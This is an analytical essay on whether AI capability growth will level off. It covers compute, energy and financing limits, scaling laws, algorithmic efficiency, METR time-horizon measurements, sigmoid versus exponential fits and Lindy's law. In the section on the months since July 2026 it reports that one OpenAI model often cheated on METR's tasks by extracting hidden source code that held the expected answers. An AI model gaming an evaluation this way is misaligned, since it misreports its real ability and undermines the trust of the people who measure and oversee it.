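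Power plants and transmission lines take years to build, so electricity could limit AI even though it is unlikely to run out physically. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. Such a run would be 400 times as large as Grok 4's, which is less than four years of growth at the recent rate. The time that signals take to travel between chips sets an engineering limit of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² operations per run on present networks, at least 6,000 times the size of Grok 4's run.

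The largest AI training runs in 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. A large site now draws about 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would pass 4 gigawatts within two years and 16 within about three and a half.

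Bigger projects also take longer. xAI built the original Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days, but Epoch AI considers one to two years more typical for that size. Meta's Hyperion, planned at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. A company that wants to grow fivefold every year therefore has to commit to its largest data centres several model generations in advance, before it knows whether the next model will sell.

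Chip supply was already tight in late 2025, and fast memory was perhaps the tightest constraint. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips, and three other companies make most of the fast memory they use. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI finds that they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

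Opinions differ on whether finance already limits AI. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three cloud companies, called capital the main bottleneck, with a gigawatt of capacity costing as much as $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Both could be right, but about different companies. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while smaller cloud companies have to build capacity before they can earn revenue from it.

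However, even the richest companies are near the limits of their income. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or use up savings. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

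These two companies can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year and goes from 20% to 80% in just under five years. If the world's grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, their share reaches 80% in about three years, at the end of 2028.

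After that, the leading companies can grow only as fast as chip production. AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so fourfold annual growth would require the world to spend about three times as much each year as the year before (4/1.3). Spending will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it then tripled every year, it would exceed world output in a little over four years. Even if it only doubled every year, it would do so in seven.

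The present growth rate therefore has a clear economic limit, although that limit would move if AI made the economy grow much faster. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, also expects growth in training compute to slow at about that time. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers it likely that the trends continue until 2030, but lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy as plausible reasons for an earlier break. Progress would not necessarily stop, because even with constant spending, companies would still add chips every year, and each generation of chips would be better than the last.

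### What scaling laws say about the ceiling

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A perfect prediction has p = 1 and a loss of zero.

Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted this formula to several hundred training runs:

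L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The fitted values were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with A and B both around 400. E, the irreducible loss, was 1.69. This loss would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because people can continue most sentences in more than one way.

The table starts with the 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Each later row has ten times more parameters and text than the row before, which takes about 100 times as much computation. The last column expresses the model's uncertainty about the next token as an equivalent number of equally likely tokens.

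| Computation | Loss | Above the floor | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 0.25 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 1.81 | 0.12 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.75 | 0.06 | 5.8 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 0 | 5.4 |

Halving the remaining loss takes about 100 times as much computation, which would take nearly three years to reach if computation grew fivefold a year. If developers run out of fresh text, the loss levels off earlier. With training data fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss could not fall below 1.85, however large the model.

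The floor, E, comes from fitting a curve to experimental results rather than from a theory of language, so it is uncertain in the same way as a fitted ceiling. A later refit of the same experiments put E at about 1.82, which would make the 1.75 in the table impossible.

Even a model with a loss of 1.75 may have much left to learn, because the loss is an average over all tokens and difficult abilities may affect very few of them. Suppose a 1,000-token text contains a long calculation whose result is a single token. If a model learns to do the calculation and raises its probability for the right result from 1% to 99%, its average loss on that text falls by only ln(99)/1,000, or about 0.005.

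The floor doesn't correspond to human ability either, because perfect prediction would require skills that no writer has. For example, a text might give a large number followed by its prime factors. The author may have chosen the factors first and multiplied them, but a model would have to find the factors from the number, which is harder and which the author may not have been able to do.

Developers also train models for goals other than prediction. A program that predicts the moves of human chess players will always make some errors, because people choose differently in the same position. Those errors don't limit how well a program can play when it is trained to win, and chess programs have long beaten human champions. Developers similarly train language models by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems, and the formula above doesn't cover that kind of training.

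The formula doesn't guarantee new abilities either. It relates loss to computation and data, so forecasting what a model will be able to do requires a second relationship, between loss and ability, which may differ from task to task.

### How quickly methods improve

Better methods let developers reach the same performance with less computation. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, collected estimates of how fast this happens:

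| Measure | Time for efficiency to double | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7× |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months (range 5–14) | 2.8× (1.8–5.3×) |
| Training translation systems | 4–6 months | 4–8× |
| Training systems that play Go | 4 months | 8× |
| Cost of running equivalent language models since 2021 | 3.6 months | 10× |

The figures for translation and Go cover short periods. The last row includes cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, so it overstates the progress in methods. The figure for training language models leaves out improvements made after the main training, some of which are worth at least a fivefold increase in computation. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold a year. Price declines vary even more than these estimates. According to Epoch, the cost of running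 a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

For some simpler problems, mathematicians have proved a limit on how efficient any method can be. A program that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons on average, and good programs come close to that. No one has proved such a limit for the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability, partly because nobody can define that task as precisely as sorting.

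The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than 1% of what one Rubin GPU and its share of the data centre use. Human ability therefore doesn't require much power, but the brain's efficiency isn't an upper limit, because nothing suggests that evolution found the most efficient design.

Without a ceiling, the past rate of improvement is the only guide, and it varies widely between fields. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of algorithms of all kinds. Nearly half of the algorithm families in it had hardly improved on very large problems over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. Methods can evidently stall for a long time, but we can't tell from the survey which group AI will resemble in ten years.

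### Could AI-run research offset diminishing returns?

Easy improvements tend to come first, so each new one takes more research. Eth and Davidson argue that AI systems could overcome this by doing the research themselves. If a better method halves the computation each system needs, the same chips can run twice as many systems to look for the next improvement.

A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Let A be the efficiency of the methods and R the amount of research effort, and suppose that

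growth rate of A = c × R / A^b,

where c is a constant and a larger b means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes c × A^(1−b). With b = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 29% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the next takes about four and the third takes three. With b = 2, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

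In this model, steady growth in R makes A grow 1/b times as fast, so we can estimate b from past data. Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software improved with how fast the number of human researchers grew. Software probably improved faster, which implies that b is below 1 and that progress would accelerate.

The main objection is that research also requires chips for experiments, and computing power grew quickly over the same period. Suppose that methods improved fourfold a year while the number of researchers grew 1.5-fold and the computing power for experiments fourfold. If progress depends only on researchers, 1/b is ln 4/ln 1.5, or 3.4, well above the threshold of 1. If people and chips contribute equally, the combined effort grew about 2.4-fold a year and 1/b falls to 1.5. With the number of chips fixed, only half of that effort can grow with A, so the relevant figure is 0.77, which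 is below the threshold, and progress slows.

Eth and Davidson reply that better methods also make experiments need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. This would restore the feedback if small experiments were enough to find improvements, but not if researchers could only test ideas on models about as large as the best ones, because those experiments would keep using as much computing power as before. A second objection is that training a new model takes months, however clever its designers are. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to shorten that time as well.

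Companies could test the first objection by giving comparable research teams very different amounts of computing power. If the teams with fewer chips found nearly as many improvements, and those improvements worked in the largest models, the case for acceleration would be much stronger. Even then, the feedback could continue only until methods approached their own limit, and nobody knows where that limit is.

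## Do measurements of AI ability show a levelling-off?

As of autumn 2026, measurements of AI ability show no general levelling-off. Scores on many individual tests have flattened, often because a score can't exceed 100%. On measures without a maximum, progress has continued at a steady or rising pace. The best-known S-curve fitted to such a measure implies a ceiling at tasks that take a person about three and a half hours, and new models passed it within months. The evidence is thinner for work that requires judgment, and the main measure becomes unreliable for tasks longer than about 16 hours.

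### Tests with a maximum score

AI researchers usually track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored as a percentage. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell apart and near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. They found high or very high saturation in 29.

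Akhtar and colleagues base their index on the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models. They divide the gap by its standard error to get R, and the index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the two models tie. Suppose the best model gets 90% on a test of 400 questions and the fifth-best gets 86%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points and an index of 0.05, which is low. But they replace the number of questions in the formula with its square root, so that a few huge tests don't dominate the results. That raises the standard error to 10 points and the index to 0.86, which they class as high.

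This choice affects the headline count. With the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the figure of 29.

The best models may also have similar scores for reasons unrelated to a limit on ability. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when these models cluster well below the maximum score, and a new kind of model can end it. Faulty tests can also cause such a cluster. Some of the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, rejected correct solutions.

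A ceiling that fits existing models well can still rise as new models appear. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied thousands of downloadable models. For six benchmarks, it estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of training computation. These scores followed sigmoids when plotted against the logarithm of computation. On four benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period's models also held for the next period's. In mathematics, newer models kept beating the curve, so a forecast that took its ceiling as final would have predicted too little progress.

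### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wanted a measure that has no maximum and that people can relate to human work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the model takes.

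METR pays professionals to do software tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If it has no usable times for a task, an expert estimates one. A model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits this curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, p is 50%. A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.7 would succeed on 81% of 15-minute tasks and 27% of eight-hour ones. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, p follows a logistic curve, but the curve describes one model at one time, so it isn't evidence about whether progress over the years follows an S-curve.

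A model with a two-hour horizon can consistently succeed on some two-hour tasks and consistently fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date to find the trend. Kwa and colleagues found a nearly straight line, with the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured many models. On the new suite, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

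### The sigmoid with its inflection point in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania challenged this reading in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to METR's older results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which means the typical error was about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 for the exponential.

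The preprint describes a plateau as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, and states that it is not a rigorous forecast. It later became a position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, with a more definite title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

Squared errors in minutes give nearly all the weight to the newest models. A 10% error in predicting GPT-5.1 Codex Max's horizon of 173 minutes adds about 300 to the sum of squares, while predicting twice GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes adds only 29. METR fitted logarithms instead, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair, and that they tested all the curves on the data used to fit them.

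A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the date of that point is enough to estimate the ceiling. In METR's older results, o3, from April 2025, is at 94 minutes and Grok 4, from July, is at 109. A straight line between them gives 103 minutes at the inflection point on 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 206 minutes. A least-squares fit to eight of the 15 models, with the inflection point fixed at that date, gives about 210 minutes, or three and a half hours. The table compares this reconstructed curve with METR's measurements.

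| Model | Reconstructed sigmoid | Measured, old suite | Measured, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.2 min | 5.4 min | 3.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 62 min | 56 min | 60 min |
| o3 (April 2025) | 83 min | 94 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 134 min | 138 min | 214 min |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025) | 172 min | 173 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 173 min | 289 min | 320 min |
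| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 189 min | – | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | about 200 min | – | at least 16 hours |

The curve fits 2025 well but earlier years badly. It puts GPT-4's horizon at about 10 seconds, roughly a thirtieth of the measured value. For GPT-2 it gives less than a thousandth of a second, although METR's shortest tasks take a person about one second. These misses look small when errors are measured in minutes, because the predicted and measured horizons are both so short.

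The close fit for 2025 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1 Codex Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes. A curve that misses by 5 minutes may be fitting noise. The old data showed a hint of a slowdown, with the horizon growing between o3 and GPT-5 at a rate that would double it every 204 days. On the new suite, the same two models imply a doubling time of 137 days.

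The first result above the ceiling came before the preprint. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, but Ge and colleagues' data end with GPT-5.1 Codex Max. That single result was weak evidence against the curve because its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 was a much clearer test because its 12-hour horizon was more than three times the ceiling.

The change of task suite doesn't explain the gap. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, the largest increase among the remeasured models, and raising the sigmoid's ceiling by 55% gives 5.4 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon is also uncertain. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that it falls to about 7 hours without the tasks whose text is public. That is still well above the adjusted ceiling, so the single sigmoid failed within weeks of publication.

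### The two-part model and the months since July 2026

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with a reason behind its shape. They treat a language model's basic ability and its ability to reason step by step as two technologies, each with its own S-curve. Leaving out some scaling constants, the horizon is

h = b(t) × (1 + r(t)),

where b is basic ability and r is what reasoning adds. Because the two multiply, a rise in reasoning can keep the total growing after basic ability flattens, much as a chain of S-curves can look exponential. The fit puts the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Without another breakthrough, the total then levels off.

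The idea has some independent support. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the subject with a rising ceiling was mathematics, where training for reasoning helps most. But the model has six main parameters for 15 data points, and other pairs of curves could probably fit about as well.

Its forecast stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026, so only measurements after that date could distinguish the two. But both forecasts were too low before then. A horizon that starts at 173 minutes in November 2025 and doubles every 196 days reaches about 4 hours in February 2026 and 6.4 hours in early July. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, or 7 by the most cautious estimate. The faster trend since 2024 came closer than either forecast.

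Reliable horizons from after July are scarce. On 26 June, METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often cheated on the tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

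The suite had become too easy. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and only 31 take 8 hours or more. METR timed people on five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. The time horizon has no maximum in theory, but METR can't measure it reliably once models solve most of the longest tasks. A chart that stops at 16 hours for this reason would look as if AI ability had levelled off.

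METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and added much longer tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. This is evidence against a plateau soon after June 2026, although a few months is a short test of a model in which growth slows gradually.

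A rougher result concerns basic ability, the other half of Ge and colleagues' model. *Think Fast*, an earlier study, measured something close to this: how long a task AI models can do when they must answer without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post by the same team, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes in 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the team's tasks, so the estimate is loose, and training a model to reason may also improve its immediate answers. Still, the estimate is hard to reconcile with a basic ability that passed its inflection point in 2024 and is levelling off.

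### Why one measure is exponential and another linear

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score by estimating test difficulty and model ability together. When models master one benchmark, a harder one can extend the scale. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI puts the recent trend at about 14 points a year, which is linear growth.

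Linear growth on one chart and exponential growth on the other can describe the same progress. Suppose that a model with ability A faces a task of length t, and that

ln(p/(1 − p)) = A − β × ln t.

At p = 50% the left-hand side is zero, so A = β × ln h, and therefore

h = exp(A/β).

If A rises by the same amount every year, h grows by the same percentage every year. The next model can do the same tasks whichever axis the chart uses, though the choice affects how dramatic the progress looks.

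Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data to estimate each model's ability from its successes and failures, without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need for it. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's trend therefore seems to capture ability well, even if the horizons are harder to interpret as hours.

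They also found that tasks lasting 2 minutes were about as hard for AI as tasks lasting 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The models of 2023 and 2024 made the easier increase, so METR's chart may overstate how much they improved. Beyond one day, lengthening the horizon could again be unusually easy, or it could be unusually hard.

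Converting index points into hours is therefore risky. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points while the horizon on METR's new suite doubled about six times, or once every 4 points. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 would correspond to a horizon of about 60 hours, but that is an extrapolation to twice the length of the longest task in the suite, not a measurement.

The conversion is safer at shorter lengths, where it gives a second test of the sigmoids. Counting from GPT-5, the ceiling of 210 minutes corresponds to an index of roughly 152, and the two-part model departs from METR's trend at an index of roughly 156. By September 2026, the best score was well above both.

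The date of an inflection point also depends on which measure is plotted. If ability starts to rise more slowly, the number of hours added to the time horizon each year can keep growing for a while, because each point of ability adds more hours than the last. A slowdown would therefore appear on Epoch's index before it appeared as an inflection point in hours. The index shows no slowdown so far.

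There is even some evidence of acceleration. In November 2026, METR published a review of internal data from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and rules out faster growth in training computation as the cause.

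The public can't check much of this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also depends partly on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

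### Reliability, judgment and resources

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over one hour. Extending METR's formula to 99% would give a horizon of roughly 15 seconds, though METR doesn't report that figure. The formula fits very short tasks poorly, because models occasionally fail even trivial ones, and measuring such a high success rate would take many more tasks.

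This is a strong objection to the claim that a model with a 12-hour horizon can replace a worker for 12 hours. It is weaker evidence of a plateau, because METR finds that the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate. The gap between one hour and 12 is about three and a half doublings, or ten months at the pace since 2024, so higher reliability may arrive later even if progress hasn't slowed.

The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can check their results. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct results, so progress on them may be faster than on other tasks. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

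In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work. The 80%-success horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If this holds up, the forecast dates for AI automating research are too early. But the OpenAI series covers only four months at one company, and the horizon was still growing. It would take several more readings on the same kinds of tasks to show that progress on real work is levelling off.

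Sceptics can also point to limits on resources. Spending on chips can't keep growing at its recent rate for long, as the previous section's estimates show. Companies have also been devoting a growing share of their computation to training with rewards, and that share can't exceed 100%. Both are good reasons to expect a slowdown eventually. In its review of Anthropic, METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in methods, computation or data over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion.

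### How long should an unexplained trend last?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, takes the failed sigmoid as a warning. He accepts that every exponential must end, but not necessarily when someone happens to analyse it. He thinks the best forecast comes from understanding what drives the trend. For a trend that nobody understands, he proposes Lindy's law, which predicts that it will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

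He illustrates the rule with a geyser. If a sign says that it last erupted 10 minutes ago, the next eruption is probably fairly soon. If the sign says 100,000 years ago, an eruption within the hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have had to arrive in the last hour of a gap of more than 100,000 years.

The formula follows from assuming that we look at a trend at a random moment in its life. Let a be its age now and T its total length. The share already over, a/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For T to exceed some length t, that share must be below a/t, so

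P(T > t) = a/t, for t ≥ a.

This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. The chance that the trend ends within the next s years is

1 − a/(a + s) = s/(a + s).

Alexander dates the rapid growth of AI models from 2019, so a is 7 years in 2026. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%, and the chance that it ends within seven is 7/14, or 50%, so the median forecast is another seven years. He calls seven years the average, but the distribution's mean is infinite because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long trends.

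The 22% depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander's own rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and growth appears to have sped up around 2024 in METR's data. The current trend would then be about two years old, with a 50% chance of ending within another two. Ge and colleagues would get a similar answer by counting from the first reasoning models in September 2024. The rule can't settle whether AI progress is one long trend or several short ones.

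With an exponent of 2 instead of 1, the chance that the trend ends within two years rises to 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median time remaining falls to 2.9 years. An exponent of 1 is right only if we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. People usually start to argue about a trend after it has run long enough to become impressive, so they may tend to see it late in its life.

The trend could also end by speeding up rather than levelling off, so the 22% covers both acceleration and slowdown.

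Alexander says the rule applies only when forecasters are truly ignorant, but AI forecasters know something about some of the inputs. A 50% chance that the present pace lasts until 2033 seems generous if it requires spending to keep growing as fast as it has recently. The pace seems much easier to sustain for two more years, and the 78% chance of that is at least reasonable.

He also argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some dangerous level must either offer a model of what will stop it or explain why they reject Lindy's law. That is a fair demand of someone who predicts a plateau by a given date, but less fair of someone who only doubts that the trend will continue, because by his own figures the chance that it changes within two years is more than one in five. People who extrapolate the exponential to a particular level must also explain what will sustain the growth until then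 and why a high score on METR's tasks would mean the same ability in ordinary work.
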